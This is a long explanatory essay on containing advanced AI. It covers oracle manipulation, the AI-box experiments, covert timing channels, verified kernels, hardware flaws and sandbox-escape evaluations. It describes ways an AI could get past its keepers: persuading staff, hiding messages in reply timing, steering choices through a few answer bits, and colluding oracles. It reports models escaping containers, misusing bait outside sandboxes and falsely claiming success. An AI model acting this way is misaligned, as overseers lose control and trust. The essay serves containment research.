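Even accurate advice can change events. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example in which an oracle, or question-answering AI, predicts a company's profit and investors read the prediction. The profit then comes to 70% of what it would have been without the prediction, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8 and the prediction is wrong. An oracle whose only goal was accuracy would do better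 to predict 10.5, because the profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would raise the profit by 75%, even though raising it was not the oracle's goal.

This problem is worse for researchers studying an opaque system. They most want to know whether the system is safe, and a yes or no is enough to answer that. If they believe a false yes, they may release the system themselves.

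The system might also persuade somebody to help it. In 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a language model he had been testing, was sentient. Google fired him after he published confidential information about LaMDA and invited a lawyer to represent it. LaMDA was far weaker than current models and probably wasn't trying to achieve anything.

More recent models are measurably persuasive. In an experiment described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Randomly chosen members of the public shifted the ratings by 4.7 points. People selected for being persuasive shifted them by 7.2 points, and the AI shifted them by 5.6 points more than that. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large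 Language Models* (2026) tested four models from 2025 and found an average effect about one and a half times that of human persuaders.

Shifting a stranger's opinion on the minimum wage is much easier than getting a trained engineer to break a security rule, so we can't infer from these results how often staff would give in. But staff may work with a system for months, and the system may need to convince only one person with the right access.

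The AI could also affect the world outside its sandbox through designs and code, because people may use them without fully understanding them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills", and of an oracle that becomes so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the hypothetical example of a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies but is also a destructive AI.

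Finally, the AI could hide a message in a covert channel, such as the timing of a program's replies. A person is unlikely to decode it, but another program or another copy of the same AI might.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky tested whether a person playing a boxed AI could persuade another person, playing its gatekeeper, to let it out. The two typed to each other for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, in March and July 2002, and both gatekeepers let him out. They had thought that nothing an AI could say would make them release it, and he had promised them $10 and $20 respectively if they held out.

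After the second game, he wrote down the rules he says he had already been following. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly, so tricking them into typing the wrong phrase doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full time, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none.

*Shut up and do the impossible!*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, bringing his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

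Yudkowsky has kept the transcripts secret because he did not want people to read the winning argument and say that it wouldn't have worked on them. Outsiders therefore can't check what changed the gatekeepers' minds, or whether it would work on the staff of a laboratory. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports winning twice, and found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and wrote a new version. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* reports that its author lost. People who write about these games chose both to play and to report the result, so their posts are not a sound basis for estimating a success rate.

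The games are still a good answer to anyone who says, "I would just keep saying no." Some people who were sure of that changed their minds within hours, and the player who persuaded them was only human. But the rules also made things easier for the AI. A single gatekeeper had sole power to release it and could not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asked for a cure for cancer, the AI player could declare that it had provided one. A laboratory can require several people to agree to a release, or give the people who talk to the system no means of releasing it. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers, but didn't have time to run them.

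### Twenty yes-or-no answers

Keepers can make it harder for an AI to persuade them by restricting its output. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that an oracle would need much longer to manipulate anyone. However, even a few bits of output can have larger effects than they seem to.

Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of remaining options, so 20 answers can pick out one option from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Suppose researchers have a computer generate a list of that many designs for a security program, and want an AI to choose the best. They ask whether the best design is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on until one design is left. The AI has sent only 20 bits, but it could have picked any design on the list. If one of them contains a disastrous flaw,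 and the researchers build whichever design the AI picks, the AI can get the flawed one built.

If somebody has checked every design first, the worst the AI can do is choose a poor one. People could check a list of 32 designs, which takes five yes-or-no answers to search, but they are unlikely to check a million. A limit on the number of bits therefore limits the harm only if people check the chosen design before building it.

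Splitting a long answer between two oracles doesn't by itself make it safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. The keepers might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half would be harmless alone, but the two might be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the keepers can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask the second.

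The keepers may also undercount the bits that get out. If a system can choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments to reply, each yes or no can carry 11 bits instead of one. Christiano proposed a filter that accepts an answer only within the first ten minutes and always reports it after exactly ten minutes. This works well against timing, but the keepers must first realize that timing can carry information.

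A study of a network's internals needs far more than 20 bits, since a single recorded run of a large model can contain many millions of numbers. It is probably much harder, though, to manipulate someone through millions of internal numbers than through a paragraph of advice. Researchers can also have software reduce a recording to one percentage, which exposes them to very little information, but then they learn only the answer to the question they thought to ask.

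### What the system can learn about its keepers

Chalmers's other requirement was that information should not leak in. In 2026 AISI tested how well one of its own sandboxes met this requirement. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how researchers deployed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all network access except internal connections that let it use language models.

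The agent identified AISI by name and worked out the full name of an employee operating it. It also identified the cloud provider, the hardware, and part of the structure of AISI's internal systems. From the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned, it reconstructed an accurate history of some of the institute's research.

AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was in a test, and AISI says removing every identifying detail might not prevent this.

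The researchers had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows that it could find these things out, but not that it would have tried without being asked. It also had tools to explore with, whereas a network that only processes inputs chosen by researchers can learn no more than those inputs reveal. But OpenClaw was running on current models, and AISI's staff are specialists in testing AI who knew exactly what they were trying to hide. If they couldn't hide their own organisation's name from this agent, it seems unlikely that anyone could stop a superintelligence with similar access from learning about its keepers.

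Information that enters the sandbox can make the AI's output more dangerous. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or other people. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human who had none. A system that knows an employee's name may already have read what that employee has published. AISI also worries that agents with access to outside services could include sensitive information in their requests.

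Keepers can restrict what they tell the system, but *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests this would help less than restricting its answers. Any question reveals something about the people asking it. They can't calculate how much a better reasoner would infer from it, so they could reveal a lot without ever finding out.

### What the remedies give up

Several proposals would close some of these paths, but each gives up something that researchers may want.

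An oracle AI answers questions but does not act in the world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found that even this limited kind of AI presents considerable challenges. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, argues that a safe oracle is still easier to define than a safe agent. Libertarians and communists would want an agent to do very different things, but they would agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

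The companion paper also suggests resetting the oracle after each run, which would disrupt any long-term plans, and putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie would work only if they all told the same one. Resetting would deprive researchers of the benefit of a long conversation, and comparing answers would require several systems of similar ability. Oracles with similar training might still give the same false answer.

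Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove the reason for manipulation with what they call a counterfactual oracle. The keepers usually shut the oracle down without any reward and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the prediction. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise, F is what actually happens, o is the oracle's prediction, and S is a score that rewards accuracy, such as −(F − o)². The oracle can earn a reward only when there is no reader to influence, so it does best to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

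That restricts which questions it can answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when the predictions stayed hidden but not when investors saw them, because publishing them changed the profits. An automatic system must also be able to score the answer, which rules out most questions about what a network's internal activity means.

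The bigger difficulty is that the design assumes the AI pursues exactly this reward, which researchers can't confirm for an opaque network. The scorer also has to be impossible to manipulate, and OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist.

The encrypted box that Christiano proposed in 2010 allows almost no observation of the AI. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it can't read. As a toy example, you could hide 3 by adding a secret 100 and hide 5 by adding a secret 200. A stranger could add 103 and 205 to get 308, and you could subtract 300 to get 8. The stranger would have done your sum without learning either number or the answer. Fully homomorphic encryption can do this for any calculation, including running an AI.

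Inside the box, everything the AI computes stays encrypted. An automatic check, also encrypted, tests the AI's output, and the keepers decrypt it only if it passes. Christiano wanted to use this setup to get a provably friendly AI out of an unfriendly one. If the encryption is secure, nobody examining the encrypted data can tell whether the AI or a harmless program is running, which is a much stronger guarantee than an ordinary sandbox offers.

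An encrypted box would be very slow, and its guarantee assumes that a mathematical problem is too hard for the AI to solve. The computer would still give off heat and radio waves, and the secret key would need protection. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes a project, begun in September 2023, to use encryption that no amount of computing power could break, but the schemes it relies on work only on quantum computers. An encrypted box also suits interpretability research poorly, because the encryption hides the network's activity from the researchers too, and they would lose the box's protection if they decrypted enough of that activity to study it.

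The check doesn't make the output harmless either, since a valid proof might also contain a threat. In a follow-up, Christiano tried to solve this by asking a series of AIs one yes-or-no question each. The first AI answers whether there is a proof of length 1, the next whether there is one of length 2, and so on until the shortest length is found. The next AI answers whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and the questions continue until the answers spell out one particular proof, which no AI has been free to choose. This takes about two questions per bit, though Christiano thought a cleverer version could extract a proof a trillion symbols long in about 80 questions.

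The scheme relied on every AI preferring its own reward to anything a false "no" might achieve. Readers objected that the AIs might cooperate without communicating, each giving up its reward so that a later one could get out. Christiano later added, "This scheme doesn't work at all." He had said in the original post that boxing was worth thinking about, but that he did not think it was a good idea.

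In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes testing AI in simulated worlds based on low-technology history or fantasy, whose inhabitants don't know about computers or about us. Magic could replace technology, letting researchers see what an AI does when it discovers something as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The inhabitants would need religions in which no god rewards kindness, because otherwise the AI might be kind only for the reward. Cannell also thinks the designers would have obligations to their creations, and suggests archiving those of moral worth instead of deleting them.

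Cannell expects the approach to add as little as one training run. But the AI would have to learn everything inside the simulation, because it would learn about our world from human writing. This rules out a language model that has already read much of the internet. Researchers could train another system of the same design in the simulated world, which would fit Cannell's main aim of comparing designs. They might learn whether a design tends to produce kind or selfish systems, but they wouldn't learn what a particular existing system knows.

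Checking extracted code before using it takes time and rules out any code that nobody can check. Testing catches ordinary errors much more reliably than deliberate ones. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, then thoroughly checking about a thousand of the answers. The checkers must choose these at random after the AI has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the answers it expects them to check. If all 1,000 are good, the keepers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the answers are bad. But if the AI corrupts only one answer in a million, checking 1,000 will turn up no corrupted answers about 99.9% of the time.

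There may also be many programs that pass every test. If there are 1,048,576, the AI's choice among them carries the same 20 bits as before, and researchers can't tell from the tests how it made that choice. They can leave it less choice by asking for the shortest program that works, or by limiting which operations the code may use. The most thorough remedy is to work out how the program works and write their own version from that understanding. This is practical for something like binary addition, but at present it would exclude most of what makes a large model worth studying.

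## Can a sandbox be proved secure?

Engineers can prove parts of a sandbox secure, but nobody seems to have published a proof that covers a whole one. They use formal verification, which means writing a precise specification and then producing a machine-checked proof that a design or program meets it. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof can cover every case, including anything a superintelligence might think of. Tegmark and Omohundro write that no system can "do what is provably impossible", however intelligent it becomes.

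Suppose a sandbox has a gate that opens when a counter reaches 7. The counter starts at 0 and goes back to 0 after 7. The program inside has two buttons, one that adds 2 and one that adds 4. Both buttons keep the counter even, so it can never reach 7. The gate would stay shut no matter which buttons a superintelligence pressed or for how long, and we know this without predicting what it would do.

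Proofs about real software can be far too long for anyone to find or read unaided. But people could let an AI they don't trust search for the proof, as long as they understand the specification and the program that checks the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, while a checker only has to confirm that each step of a given proof follows the rules. Checkers can also be short, and Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics that has a checker only 300 lines long.

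### The argument from completeness

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that people need such proofs, because a system that has no proof of safety can be broken. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People describe a computer exactly, including its starting state and what it does next for every state and input.
2. They write down a safety property, such as "no sequence of inputs opens the gate".
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, anything true of every system that fits a description has a proof from that description.
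4. The computer has a finite number of states, and the description settles what it does. If the property has no proof, it is therefore false, and some sequence of inputs violates it.
5. A powerful enough AI may find that sequence, and a malicious one would use it.
6. People therefore need computers that they can prove safe.

The argument holds as far as the fourth step, and for a finite machine it hardly relies on Gödel. In principle, people could list every state the machine can reach. If the list includes a forbidden state, the inputs that lead to it break the machine. Otherwise, the list proves that the machine can't reach one. For the counter, the list is 0, 2, 4 and 6.

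But a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Nobody could list them all, so people need a shortcut like "both buttons keep the counter even". The theorem doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists, or that anyone will find it. Keepers who lack a proof can't tell whether their sandbox has a hole or is secure but hard to reason about.

The fifth step is weaker. If a gate opens to a 256-bit password, nobody can prove that a stranger will never get in, because a stranger could guess the password. But that would take about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average, far more than any computer could make. Tegmark and Omohundro think malicious AGIs would very likely find and exploit the flaws in anything without a proof. That is plausible for ordinary software, given how many flaws AI has already found there, but it doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

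The first step is the hardest, because people have to write the description. If the description leaves something out, a property of the real machine may be impossible to prove only because another machine that fits the description would violate it. If the description is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to the real machine. For example, if a worn part makes one of the buttons occasionally add 1, the real counter can reach 7, although the theorem is still true of the counter as described. Similarly, some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit affected the output without any connection that should have allowed them to.

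Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem and list hardware among their unsolved challenges. Engineers would have to model a physical device as a computation, work out how far the real device can depart from that model, and use the result to derive limits on what the device can do. They would also have to know that the manufacturer built the chip as designed, because a proof about the intended design would not reveal an extra component hidden in the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which a rare instruction gradually charges such a component until it opens a back door.

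### What the seL4 proofs establish

The best-known verified kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, which means it does as little as possible and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that it has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel and its proofs.

Programs on seL4 can act only through capabilities. A capability is a reference to one object, such as a piece of memory, together with the rights to use it. The kernel keeps capabilities where no program can forge them, so a program that holds none for the network can't use the network. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, describes the three main things that seL4's developers have proved:

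- **Correctness:** the C code does what an abstract specification says it should.
- **Integrity:** a program can change only what its capabilities allow it to change.
- **Confidentiality:** a program can learn only what its capabilities allow it to read.

Confidentiality is the hardest of these to state precisely. A simplified version compares two runs of the same computer that differ only in the private data of program A. If program B can never notice a difference between the runs, nothing about that data has reached B. Write s ~ t when B cannot tell state s from state t. The proof then has to show that

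if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t),

where step(s) is the state that follows s. If this holds for every single step, it holds for any number of steps, just as the counter stays even however often somebody presses the buttons. To contain an AI, keepers would put it in A's place and the outside world in B's. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that seL4's version of this proof took 27,756 lines and about 51 person-months.

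The proofs apply only to particular configurations and processors, and they assume that the hardware works and the system starts up correctly. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) adds that the proofs assume memory operations happen one at a time and in order, which is not always true of modern processors with several cores. They do not require trust in the C compiler, because the developers extended the correctness proof to the binary code that the processor runs. But the proofs do not show whether keepers have handed out the right capabilities. If somebody gives the AI a capability for the network by mistake, seL4 will let it use the network.

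The proofs also leave out timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that seL4's verification "has no concept of time". If A's private data makes one run take twice as long as the other, the comparison above still treats the runs as identical, because the states contain no clock. A real program could measure the delay and read it as a signal.

Researchers have since built an experimental version of seL4 that gives programs separate copies of the kernel and takes extra precautions when it switches between them. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) aims to extend the existing proofs to cover timing, starting from a version of the kernel that gives each group of programs fixed turns. Such a proof needs an accurate description of the parts of a processor that affect its speed, but manufacturers don't usually publish a complete one.

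How much this gap matters depends on the study. Timing is a serious problem if the AI shares a processor with a program that can reach the internet. If the AI runs alone on a disconnected computer, the researchers' own recording equipment may be the only thing that can receive a timing signal.

### Spectre, Meltdown and KRACK

Several well-known security failures happened because sound reasoning relied on a false assumption. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in how processors save time. A modern processor predicts which instructions will come next, starts on them early, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work was assumed to have no effect, but it changed which data the processor kept in its cache, a small, fast memory. A program could detect the change by timing later operations.

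Meltdown affected processors that let a program's early work use memory the program had no permission to read, so it was wrong to assume that the processor enforces memory permissions. Spectre made another program do early work on a wrong guess, which revealed data that the program would never have revealed by running normally. People had wrongly assumed that they needed to consider only the instructions a program actually carries out. *Citadel* (2023), a proposal for defending against Spectre, notes that such attacks can defeat almost all isolation mechanisms, including those that separate containers or virtual machines.

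A proof that a kernel is secure on a correct processor remained valid after these discoveries, but the processors people were running their kernels on didn't match that description.

The KRACK attack exploited a weakness that a security proof did not cover, rather than a false assumption behind the proof. When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges messages with the network to agree on an encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could decrypt some of the traffic without learning the key.

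The proof had not specified when a device should start using the key, and an attacker could make a device install the same key again. Reinstalling the key reset a counter used by the encryption, so its values repeated. The key exchange did keep the key secret, and the encryption was secure as long as the counter never repeated, but nobody had proved that the exchange would prevent it from repeating.

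A sandbox has many points where separate parts connect. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server that they had permission to contact. Even a perfect proof that their virtual machines were isolated from the host would have left that route open.

### Does computability theory rule out containment?

Some researchers argue that mathematics is on the other side. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. They start from Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, and the argument uses it as follows:

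1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker, which can tell for every program and input whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input, and build a new program that first runs T on that input and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. By asking the harm checker about the new program, we could find out whether T stops.
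5. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it is about predicting harm. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sandbox that blocks every connection doesn't have to predict anything. The proof itself depends on isolation being possible, because its third step works only if running T cannot harm anyone. They justify this step by noting that a Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer, "is isolated from the external world".

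The result also rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so it does not show that any particular program is beyond analysis. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point about the halting problem. They mention about 40 Turing machines, with only five internal states, that people believed would run forever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled whether each five-state machine halts, with a computer-checked proof. No single method can do this for machines of every size, but keepers only need to settle whether their own sandbox is secure, and they can design it to be easy to analyse.

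In reply to a similar point, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could verify a small kernel that it runs on, since the kernel can stay simple however complicated the AI becomes.

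The theorem is a bigger obstacle to checking what comes out of the sandbox. No automatic filter can release every harmless program an AI writes and block every harmful one. Researchers could instead use a filter that releases a program only with a proof that it is harmless. This filter would reject some harmless programs, but it would never release a harmful one as long as the researchers had specified harm correctly.

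### Can anyone specify safety in the real world?

That proviso is central to a dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI, a more ambitious programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an AI's effects meet the specification. The programme would cover effects well beyond a sandbox, such as what happens when somebody uses a DNA sequence that an AI designed.

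In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a good enough symbolic description of the world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but their proofs didn't cover the landing itself, or even whether a defective transistor might stop the software from working. By one analysis, perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

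The threats people worry about most are even harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, all of them more complicated. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the real machine matches the one in the proof. They would have to inspect the hardware continually for hidden back doors and manufacturing defects, and the access this requires could create new security problems.

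A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. They suggested narrower guarantees, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, which would not require simulating a human body. Martinez Suñe adds that the programme does not require proof of a zero failure rate, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. These corrections are fair, but a probability calculated from a poor model of the world may be badly wrong.

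A later defence of the programme, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, names Dickson's essay and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial criticisms. In the talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. One commenter on the defence calls the idea of verifying any non-trivial safety property "risible", and another thinks more secure software is the most useful part of the plan.

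Much of this criticism does not apply to a sandbox, because isolation is one of the easier things to specify. Keepers need to say which memory, devices and connections a program may use, which does not require a model of human biology. But Dickson's point about hardware still applies in full. The problem of specifying harm also applies once people read the AI's answers, because no one knows how to write a specification that excludes manipulative answers and still allows informative ones.

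### What AI has done to the cost

The original seL4 verification took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 435 lines of C. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel's tens of millions of lines would take tens of thousands of person-years. This is why verified kernels are small and most sandboxes rely on unverified software.

AI may change this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model to write seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems it had not seen in training. It proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. The new model has only 7 billion parameters, so the figure probably understates what the strongest models can do now. But people had already worked out which theorems to prove, and the model received relevant definitions and earlier results to build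 on.

Models often make mistakes when writing proofs, but these aren't dangerous if the proof checker works. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example in which two reasoning models recognised that a theorem came from seL4 but misused one of the project's specialised proof techniques. Isabelle, the program that checks seL4's proofs, rejects such attempts. The paper's own method has a model suggest proof steps, repairs them automatically, and keeps only those that Isabelle accepts.

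In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) had AI models write the specification as well as the proof. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework that turns an AI's decisions into actions. Their proof assumes that the AI may return any action, and shows that the framework will still read files only in an approved folder, use only approved tools, and stop after a set number of steps. As with the two buttons, greater capability gives the AI no advantage at this boundary. Each run of the process used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), and the final check of each path through the framework took at most 2.5 seconds.

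The guarantee is stronger when the list of permitted actions is narrower. If the list includes running any command on the computer, the proof guarantees very little. Moon and Varshney also assume that the AI can affect the outside only through the framework, which runs on unverified software and hardware.

They also found a subtle way for an AI-written specification to go wrong. In one setting, a safety rule referred to a field that the AI had left empty. The rule was true in the same way that "every recorded visitor has a pass" is true if nobody records any visitors. The proof was therefore valid and passed all three quality checks, but the rule protected nothing. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI's help, which may require a lot of reading. When Alhindi used seL4 to run a team of five AI agents, the report listing every object and permission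 in the system was 60,207 lines long, although a much shorter policy file had generated the system's design.

### How much of a sandbox has anyone verified?

The largest recent project is Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart on some of the company's cloud computers. It is a small program beneath the rest of the virtual machine software, and that software can reach customers' data only through it. Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025) announced about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. By 2026 there were about 330,000, according to Becker, Chong and colleagues, who say the proofs do not yet cover some of the code that manages devices and interrupts. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* notes that the proofs assume the compiler and the hardware work correctly. Even so, customers can now rent a computer on which the isolation between virtual machines is largely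 proved.

A smaller project shows how proofs can catch experts' mistakes. Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) is a software sandbox that inspects a program before running it and accepts only approved instructions. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) reports that earlier versions had flaws because some approved instructions could change the processor's registers in ways the developers had not expected. They have now proved that no program the sandbox accepts can read outside its own region of memory. The proof is almost entirely automatic and needs only about 20 handwritten lines.

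| Project | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel keeps programs within their capabilities | Hardware, start-up, timing, and software outside the kernel |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Virtual machines cannot read or change each other's private data through the verified operations | Hardware, the compiler, and some handling of devices and interrupts |
| LFI | Accepted programs cannot read outside their own memory region | Hardware, and the rest of the computer's software |
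| PocketFlow | The framework carries out only permitted actions | Hardware, the operating system, and any route around the framework |

Alhindi's system comes closer to a complete sandbox for agents. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment on seL4, and the kernel decides which of them can communicate. In a standard test of attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads, this cut the attacks' success rate from 48% to 7%. When the attackers controlled the agent's own code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks. The remaining attacks presumably misused permissions that the agents needed for their work, and capability checks do not detect such misuse.

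But the language model ran elsewhere. The agents contacted it over a network, through unverified software on the host, and the whole system ran on a simulated processor. The kernel therefore limited the effects of the model's decisions but did not contain the computer that ran the model. That computer would normally need graphics processors, which none of these proofs cover.

A research sandbox could be much simpler than a system for running useful agents. Researchers could record slow runs on a disconnected computer with ordinary processors, use a verified kernel, and perhaps verify the recording software too. They would still need to inspect and test the processors, because a proof about a design can't show that the manufacturer followed it.

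## What can testing a sandbox show?

Testing can show that a sandbox is insecure, but it can't show that one is secure enough to contain a superintelligence. Researchers have to test anyway, because existing proofs of security don't cover the hardware or most of the software that a large model needs.

Some tests measure whether a model can get out of its sandbox, and others measure whether it will. These are easy to mix up. If a dog stays in the garden all afternoon, the fence may be high enough, or the dog may like the garden. You can test the fence by watching a dog that wants to get out, and you can test whether a dog will choose to stay by leaving the gate open.

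### Can it get out?

In March 2026, researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which a model has to break out of a container. The researchers deliberately put a known flaw in each container. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that the best of the models they first tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, escaped in about half of their attempts.

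The researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, to contain any damage from a successful escape. They put a secret string in the virtual machine, outside the container, so a model could prove that it had escaped by reading the string. This is more reliable than asking the model, because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed attempts that the researchers examined.

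Testing one sandbox inside another requires an outer sandbox that researchers already trust. They can test a container inside a virtual machine, for example, because the virtual machine is stronger. But they can't test their strongest sandbox this way, and that is presumably the one they would choose for a superintelligence.

The first scores were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. It could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the earlier models, so the larger budget may explain some of the improvement. It failed 14 times, each time because it crashed the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent.

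The test covers only flaws that were already public. It leaves out unknown vulnerabilities, attacks on the virtual machine monitor, attacks through the hardware, and attempts to persuade staff. The results are therefore good evidence that a container with a known flaw will not hold a current model, but much weaker evidence about a carefully configured and patched container. The public tasks also can't show how much better the next model is, because one model has already solved them all. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* mentions a private set of tasks.

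Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Among the first models, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A model that fails with a small budget might therefore succeed with a larger one, and Marchand and colleagues warn against treating a lack of escapes as proof that a sandbox has no flaw. Opus 4.5 also did about twice as well on hard tasks when the researchers told it what the flaw was, so in some of its failures it could have used the flaw but didn't find it.

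A model may also fail because it doesn't try. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, and the older GPT-5 in 50%. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget, and in nearly half of all its attempts it wrote something that looked like a refusal. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have made it a worse agent, but they can't tell. If it was partly unwilling, its score understates what it could do.

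### Will it?

Anthropic's Siren test, published in November 2026, gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, without telling it that it may leave. Outside the sandbox is bait that would help it finish the task, such as a password, a file or a simulated internet service (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*).

Anthropic built 26 of these sandboxes and combined them with different tasks and temptations to make more than 1,700 scenarios. Each sandbox sits inside a hardened outer one, as in AISI's test. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that six Claude models took the test without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

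The recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios. They usually did not misuse what they found. Anthropic defines misuse as using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, but the rate for Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models was between 0.6% and 1.6%. In a set of 1,700 scenarios, that is about 440 cases for Mythos 5 and between 10 and 27 for each of those last four models.

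Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models did better, but it thinks training them to respect boundaries may have helped (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

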